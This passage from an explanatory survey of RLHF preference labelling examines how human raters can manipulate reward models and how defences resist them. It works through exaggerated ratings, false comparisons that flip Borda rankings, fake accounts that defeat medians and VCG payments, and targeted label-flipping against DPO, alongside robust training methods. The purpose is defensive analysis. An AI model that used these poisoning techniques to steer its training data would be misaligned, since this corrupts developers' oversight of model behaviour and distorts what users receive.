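The best compromise combined peer prediction with a statistical model of how harsh and reliable each grader was. One version was among the better methods at measuring quality, and students gained essentially nothing from any of the dishonest strategies the researchers simulated. However, the researchers tried only a few simple strategies, and the grades ran from 0 to 10, which gives much more information than a choice between two answers.

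Burrell and Schoenebeck also reply to the argument for occasional checks, saying that needing fewer checks is a different goal from finding payments that are both fair and hard to manipulate, so the 2016 result doesn't rule out peer prediction. They leave the problem of shared cues that raters can pick up with little effort to later work.

In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes ran similar simulations on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, Shnayder and Parkes found that real grades probably violate some common assumptions of peer prediction, especially when graders can choose from many scores. This should be less of a problem for labels with only two options.

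Payments also can't create an opinion that a rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. If different raters react to the same cue in the same way, peer prediction will pay them for it, even though their labels are weak evidence of what they value.

### Experiments with people

The most direct experiment gave discouraging results. For *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers to play a game in which children visit a house on Halloween. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears, then told a clown which they had. The house gave out the two sweets in one of two known proportions, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. The clown paid players under a peer-prediction rule from the same family as the 2005 method.

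In the first version, three players each earned $1.50 in a round if they all reported M&M's, and an average of $0.91 if they were all honest. By the end of 20 rounds, about 46% of groups had settled on always reporting M&M's and about 5% on reporting honestly. In a second version, players earned the same amount for agreeing on either sweet, and 36% of groups settled on reporting gummy bears, the more common one.

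The researchers then tried two four-player versions that removed the equilibria in which everyone gives the same report, or made them pay very little. Players mostly stopped using those strategies, but no group settled on honesty. When they instead received a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds of workers were honest throughout.

The game differed from labelling in ways that made collusion easier. Players stayed in the same small group and saw a summary of the others' reports after each round, whereas players on flat pay played alone. Being honest also took no effort, because players only had to report the sweet they saw. The researchers suggest that peer prediction may do better where honest work is much harder than gaming the rule. They didn't test Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, which pays nothing for blind agreement.

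Other experiments have had better results. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey of psychologists about questionable research practices. Those who received Bayesian truth serum incentives admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. They were probably more honest, although nobody could check the answers.

At the Swiss university EPFL, students on an artificial intelligence course graded quizzes for extra credit. Those rewarded under a version of the peer truth serum graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that the experiment doesn't show whether the students were more honest or just tried harder. A developer might not mind, since both honesty and effort would improve the labels.

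### Use in practice

No labelling company is publicly known to pay raters through peer prediction. The closest recent use involves AI models instead of people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores one model's answer by how much it helps another, possibly weaker, model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that honest and informative answers better predict what others will say.

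Explaining the rules to raters may be one obstacle. Gao, Mao and colleagues gave workers an 11-page tutorial, mostly pictures, and up to three attempts at a quiz. Of those who tried the quiz, 79% passed. An honest rater may also find it hard to accept losing money because of how two strangers judged other answers.

A developer could start by calculating the scores without tying pay to them, and use low scores to choose which accounts to review. Raters would then have less reason to coordinate, but the scores would also give them no reason to work harder. A low score could come from unusual taste, so the reviewer would have to look at the rater's labels.

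All of these payments rely on raters wanting the money. Chen, Feng and Yu explicitly exclude people who want to distort the ranking, and such a person might accept the lost pay to do so.

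## What if raters care about how the model behaves?

Some raters would give up part of their pay to make a model share their tastes or politics. They can be careful and still give false labels, because a false label sometimes moves the model closer to what they want. A developer would like a strategyproof way of combining labels, one where no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

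### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose five raters use a numerical scale to report how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, and the values they actually prefer are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The developer can set the chatbot's level of detail to the mean of their reports or to the median, the middle value.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 (all honest) | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 26 | 8 | 4 |
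| 2, 3, 4, 5, 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and three fake accounts at 26 | 12.25 | 5.5 |

The last rater moves the mean from 4 to 8 by reporting 26. That is no closer to the rater's ideal of 6, but a report of 16 would bring the mean to exactly 6. Neither report moves the median. A rater above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and could lower it only by reporting a number below 4. With the median, nobody can gain by lying if each person has one account and wants a result close to their ideal.

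Fake accounts break this protection. In the last row, the rater honestly reports 6 from one account and adds three fake accounts, which moves the median to 5.5. The fake accounts don't need to exaggerate, because three more reports of 6 would have the same effect. A fourth fake account would bring the median to 6.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates answers 0 or 10 out of 10 to pull the average towards their real opinion. Raters can exaggerate even when they only choose between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who mildly prefers A might choose it 73% of the time, while someone who strongly prefers it almost always does. A rater can therefore make a mild preference look strong by choosing A every time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals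 the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that, in a simplified model of RLHF, such overstatement always helps the rater. Asking raters how much better A is gives them another way to exaggerate.

### How a false label about one pair can decide another

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that reward models can also be manipulated in a less obvious way. When raters disagree, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, each answer's average share of wins against the other answers. The proof of this result assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

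Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of comparisons against B and all of them against C, so its average win rate is 80%. The two raters who prefer B can change the result by claiming that C is better than A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two raters falsely prefer C to A | 60% | 70% | 20% |

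B now has the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B and nobody has lied about that pair. A developer who checked only the labels comparing A with B would find nothing wrong. If C is plainly bad, a golden question could expose the two raters, so the trick is safer for them when C is almost as good as A.

People with strong minority needs may have a sympathetic reason to do this. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The grants matter a great deal to the minority who need them, but an honest comparison doesn't record how much they matter. They prove that no method using comparisons alone can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

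*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators can start to label strategically once they understand how a developer combines their labels. One defence it lists is a Condorcet-consistent rule, which picks the answer that beats every other head to head, if there is one. In the example, A would still win after the false labels, because it beats B and C by three votes to two.

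Switching rules doesn't remove the problem in general. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies methods for merging several people's rankings into one, where a voter gains if the merged ranking disagrees with their true ranking on fewer pairs. It shows that with four or more alternatives, no strategyproof method both treats all voters alike and returns their shared ranking when they all agree.

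### How much one strategic rater can gain or destroy

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model raters who care about the finished chatbot rather than any single label. Each of k raters labels n fixed pairs of answers. A rater values an answer by adding up weighted features, such as detail and warmth, and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater labels as if they had different weights. The developer wants the chatbot that gives raters the highest average benefit.

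In one of their examples, restated here with those two features, the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A gives a total benefit of 1 and B gives 0.75, so the developer chooses A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

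The researchers also prove that a single strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose 100 raters each care a little about accuracy, and one rater wants something that B provides in a tiny amount. B is also full of bold text, which nobody cares about. The one rater can make B win by pretending to care about bold text as much as the other 100 together care about accuracy. The total benefit could fall from about 1 to 0.01, and that rater would gain only 0.01.

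This example requires each honest rater's preference to be a hundredth as strong as the one the strategic rater claims. A developer could block this manipulation by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall strength, but that would also erase real differences in how much people care.

### Why a perfect rule costs so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible benefit in the worst case. That is 80% with five raters and 99% with 100, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the loss.

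The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the theorem shows that one fixed voter must decide every election. The researchers turn an election into a labelling problem as follows:

1. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to the same prompt, and each voter becomes a rater.
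2. A rater gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the others.
3. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. It must always follow one rater, or else choose between the same two answers whatever the raters say.

Suppose five raters have five different favourites but share a second choice. The shared choice would give them a total benefit of almost 5, while any one rater's favourite would give a total of only about 1. Following a single rater loses about 80% of the possible benefit, even if that rater is chosen by lottery. A rule restricted to two answers can do even worse, because both may be answers that no rater wants.

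### A cautious median

A developer can do better by accepting a small incentive to lie and making some assumptions about what the model can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that works in four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Work out a range of weights that plausibly fit those labels.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every value in those ranges.
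4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a best choice. With a limited number of labels, the estimate can get a rater's preference wrong, and some false labels may happen to correct for that. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof, which means that lying can still help, but only up to a limit:

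largest gain from lying ≈ constant × κ × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater. The value of κ is larger when a rater's pairs reveal less about some ways the model could behave. With four times as many equally informative labels, the largest possible gain halves.

This guarantee requires raters' preferences to follow the weighted-sum model, with features the developer already knows. The features must also be independent, so that the model can combine any amount of detail with any amount of warmth. Otherwise a rater might gain by misreporting their preference on one feature to influence another. The developer must also know which accounts belong to the same person, because the median doesn't protect against one person using several accounts, as the fake-account example shows.

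The method also needs many labels from each rater. Apart from constants and the effect of coverage, its shortfall from the best model is at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With ten times as many raters, a developer would need a hundred times as many labels from each to keep the second term the same. The raters for NVIDIA's 2025 dataset each gave far too few labels for the guarantee to mean much. A team like OpenAI's 40 raters for InstructGPT, who each labelled hundreds of prompts, is closer to what the method needs.

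### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the impossibility result differently. In their model, a chatbot only chooses between two answers, and the developer settles each choice with a vote that ignores how strongly people feel. Voting for the answer you like less can then only hurt you.

They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches such a vote if every rater always clicks their favourite and the training pairs resemble the choices the chatbot will face later. On average, the chatbot then affects people as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed that person's choice.

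This result differs from the Borda example, where raters always clicked one answer and could still gain by lying, because the developer uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the chatbot's choices reflect the raters' split, so an answer that 60% prefer is chosen about 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer looks for the answer with the highest score. RLHF for chatbots is probably closer to the second case, because training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers and there are far more than two ways to answer a prompt.

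Ignoring strength of feeling also has a drawback. If one person strongly needs something that everyone else mildly dislikes, following random raters will usually deny it to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. In four real datasets, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot dataset would have been worse off than if the chatbot had chosen at random. Ordinary RLHF and maximising the total benefit would also have left some people worse off than random choice.

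### Making people pay for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers several groups that each give the developer a reward model. It shows that if training maximises the groups' total benefit and nobody pays, a group can often gain by misreporting. For example, it can understate how much it likes a mediocre output so that the model produces its favourites more often.

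According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, many payment designs extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges people for the harm their reports cause to others. Suppose each unit of benefit in the detail-and-warmth example is worth $100. If the first rater is honest, the developer chooses A, which is the second rater's favourite. The first rater gets $50 of benefit and pays nothing. If the first rater lies, the benefit rises to $75, but the second rater loses $50, so the first must pay $50 and is left with $25.

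Fake accounts can defeat this payment rule. Suppose the first rater uses two accounts that each claim B is worth $100 and A is worth nothing. B would win with only one of the accounts, so neither account changes the outcome by itself, and the rater gets the full $75 without paying anything.

Payments like these might suit a few companies that train a model together and know one another's identities. They would be odd in a rater pool, because a developer would be asking workers to pay for influence, and richer raters could afford more of it. Hao and Duan also note that billing people is difficult.

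### Giving accurate raters more influence

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward raters with influence instead of money. Each rater reports how likely an answer is to be right, for example a claim that a road is congested. The platform combines the reports, later learns the truth from road sensors, and updates each rater's weight:

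new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The setting α controls how quickly weights change. As in the forecast-based payments of Miller and colleagues, an honest report has the lowest expected squared error, so exaggerating reduces the rater's influence.

A cruder formula can have the opposite effect. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60%, but 0.6 from reporting 80%. Hao and Duan also prove that raters can manipulate Dawid–Skene-style methods by reporting what they expect the majority to report.

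With five raters and 100 rounds, their formula sets α at about 0.12. A rater with an average squared error of 0.1 would end up with about 12 times the weight of one with an error of 0.3. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed limit on how far the platform's average error can exceed that of the best single rater.

For most preference labels, no sensor later reveals the right answer. Hao and Duan also assume that raters want as much weight as possible for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real people care about what the model does. Such people could gain influence by reporting honestly and then use it for a few false reports, as with other reputation scores.

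Whether the median prevents lying also depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan (2024) assume that raters want the system to select their own report, and conclude that raters then have a reason to lie even under the median. In the earlier example with values from 2 to 6, the rater who wants 6 could report 4 for a chance of being selected.

### When someone only wants to do damage

A strategyproof rule gives people with a stake in the result a reason to be honest, but it gives no such reason to a saboteur who benefits from a worse model. To guard against saboteurs, a developer needs training methods that limit the harm false labels can do.

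The simplest methods assume that labels flip at random at a known rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a robust version of DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

If a fifth of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), the formula counts the recorded label 1.33 times and subtracts the opposite label 0.33 times, so the errors cancel on average. When half are wrong (ε = 0.5), the labels are pure noise and the formula divides by zero. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory but in practice tunes it on held-out data.

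An attacker chooses which labels to flip. Suppose 200 pairs in a dataset of 20,000 concern a certain company, and an attacker flips all 200. The overall error rate is 1%, so a correction that assumes a uniform error rate would treat those labels as 99% reliable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. In theory, this recovers the model that clean labels would have produced, but the estimates are guaranteed to converge quickly only if the reward model is good at the start.

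*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives every label its own error term and assumes that most of these terms are zero. An isolated label that disagrees with the rest can then have a large error term instead of shifting the scores. This allows for deliberate errors, but it will probably work poorly when an attacker supplies most of the labels on a subject, because the honest labels would then look like the exceptions.

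*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who can see all the data and change any share ε of it, including the answers. The method alternates between fitting a reward model and setting aside the share ε of labels that fit it worst. It then chooses an AI model that does well even under a pessimistic reading of the remaining labels.

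The guarantee depends on how much of the model's possible behaviour the data covers. With thorough coverage, the maximum loss is roughly proportional to the corrupted share of the data, ε, so reducing that share from 4% to 1% cuts the maximum loss by 75%. With weaker coverage, the maximum loss depends on √ε or the fourth root of ε, and the same reduction cuts it by only 50% or about 30%. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), a loss proportional to ε is the best guarantee possible in closely related problems. Collecting more data therefore doesn't remove the damage if the attacker's share stays the same.

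*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) counts false labels instead of measuring their share. In its setting, the developer collects one comparison per round, and the extra loss is at most proportional to the total number of flipped labels. The average harm per round from a fixed 100 false labels would shrink as rounds accumulate, but an attacker who keeps flipping 1% of labels could keep doing the same average harm.

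Setting aside the labels that fit worst can also remove honest minority opinions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a method called Trim-K, which removes the K pairs whose labels would affect training most if flipped, without judging the labels themselves. The size of that effect depends on how different the two answers are, so an attacker can't hide a pair by changing its label. A softer version gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them.

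Removing pairs with very different answers may also remove the pairs that teach the model the most. The paper's general upper bound on how much Trim-K can distort training is no lower than the maximum effect of K flipped labels on ordinary DPO. The method helps if the removed pairs would have taught the model much the same things as the remaining pairs. In the paper's experiments, removing pairs helped most when the attacker concentrated on high-impact ones. The theory covers a simplified kind of model, and the developer has to guess K.

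Experiments with random errors are a weaker test of these defences. *CompassDPO* (2026) flips up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset at random. Every method gets worse as this share rises, though the robust ones degrade more slowly than ordinary DPO.

### How likely strategic rating is

A paid rater usually has little to gain from steering a model. If the 6,400 raters in NVIDIA's dataset had contributed equally, a rater who chose A every time instead of 73% of the time would have raised A's overall share by about 0.004 percentage points. In a team of 40, the increase would be about 0.7 points, which is still a small reward for risking a job.

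Raters also rarely know how a developer combines their labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that published pipelines differ strikingly in how they select raters and combine their judgements, often with no stated reason. Not knowing the method makes precise manipulation harder, but a rater can still see that always choosing chatty answers will favour chatty models.

The threat is greater when one group controls many accounts, or when the raters are volunteers. People who volunteer to judge an AI model may do so because they care about the result. They have no wages to lose, can organise in public, and can often choose the subject. A hundred people who agree to vote the same way could supply most of the labels on an obscure political dispute. Tournesol relies on volunteers to rate videos, and its operators limit the influence of untrusted accounts partly because of this risk.

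Product users can choose their subjects too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should reduce the influence of careless users, but not that of users who lie about only one subject.

There is little evidence from real rater pools. The papers on strategic raters prove what they could gain, but none documents a rater who lied to steer a language model. The anonymous contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst output was a saboteur with no particular behaviour to promote. As of early 2025, Arena's operators hadn't noticed any manipulation of their ranking either.

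Hao and Duan cite two examples from other settings. Many Mechanical Turk workers lie in answer to screening questions, such as those about their age or the devices they own, to get better-paid tasks. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence. The forecasters may also want to avoid complaints, since people mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

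The best evidence that people distort ratings to get the result they want comes from consumer reviews, where sellers pay for praise because it raises their sales. Someone who cares about a chatbot's politics has less money at stake, but can give false feedback without paying anyone.
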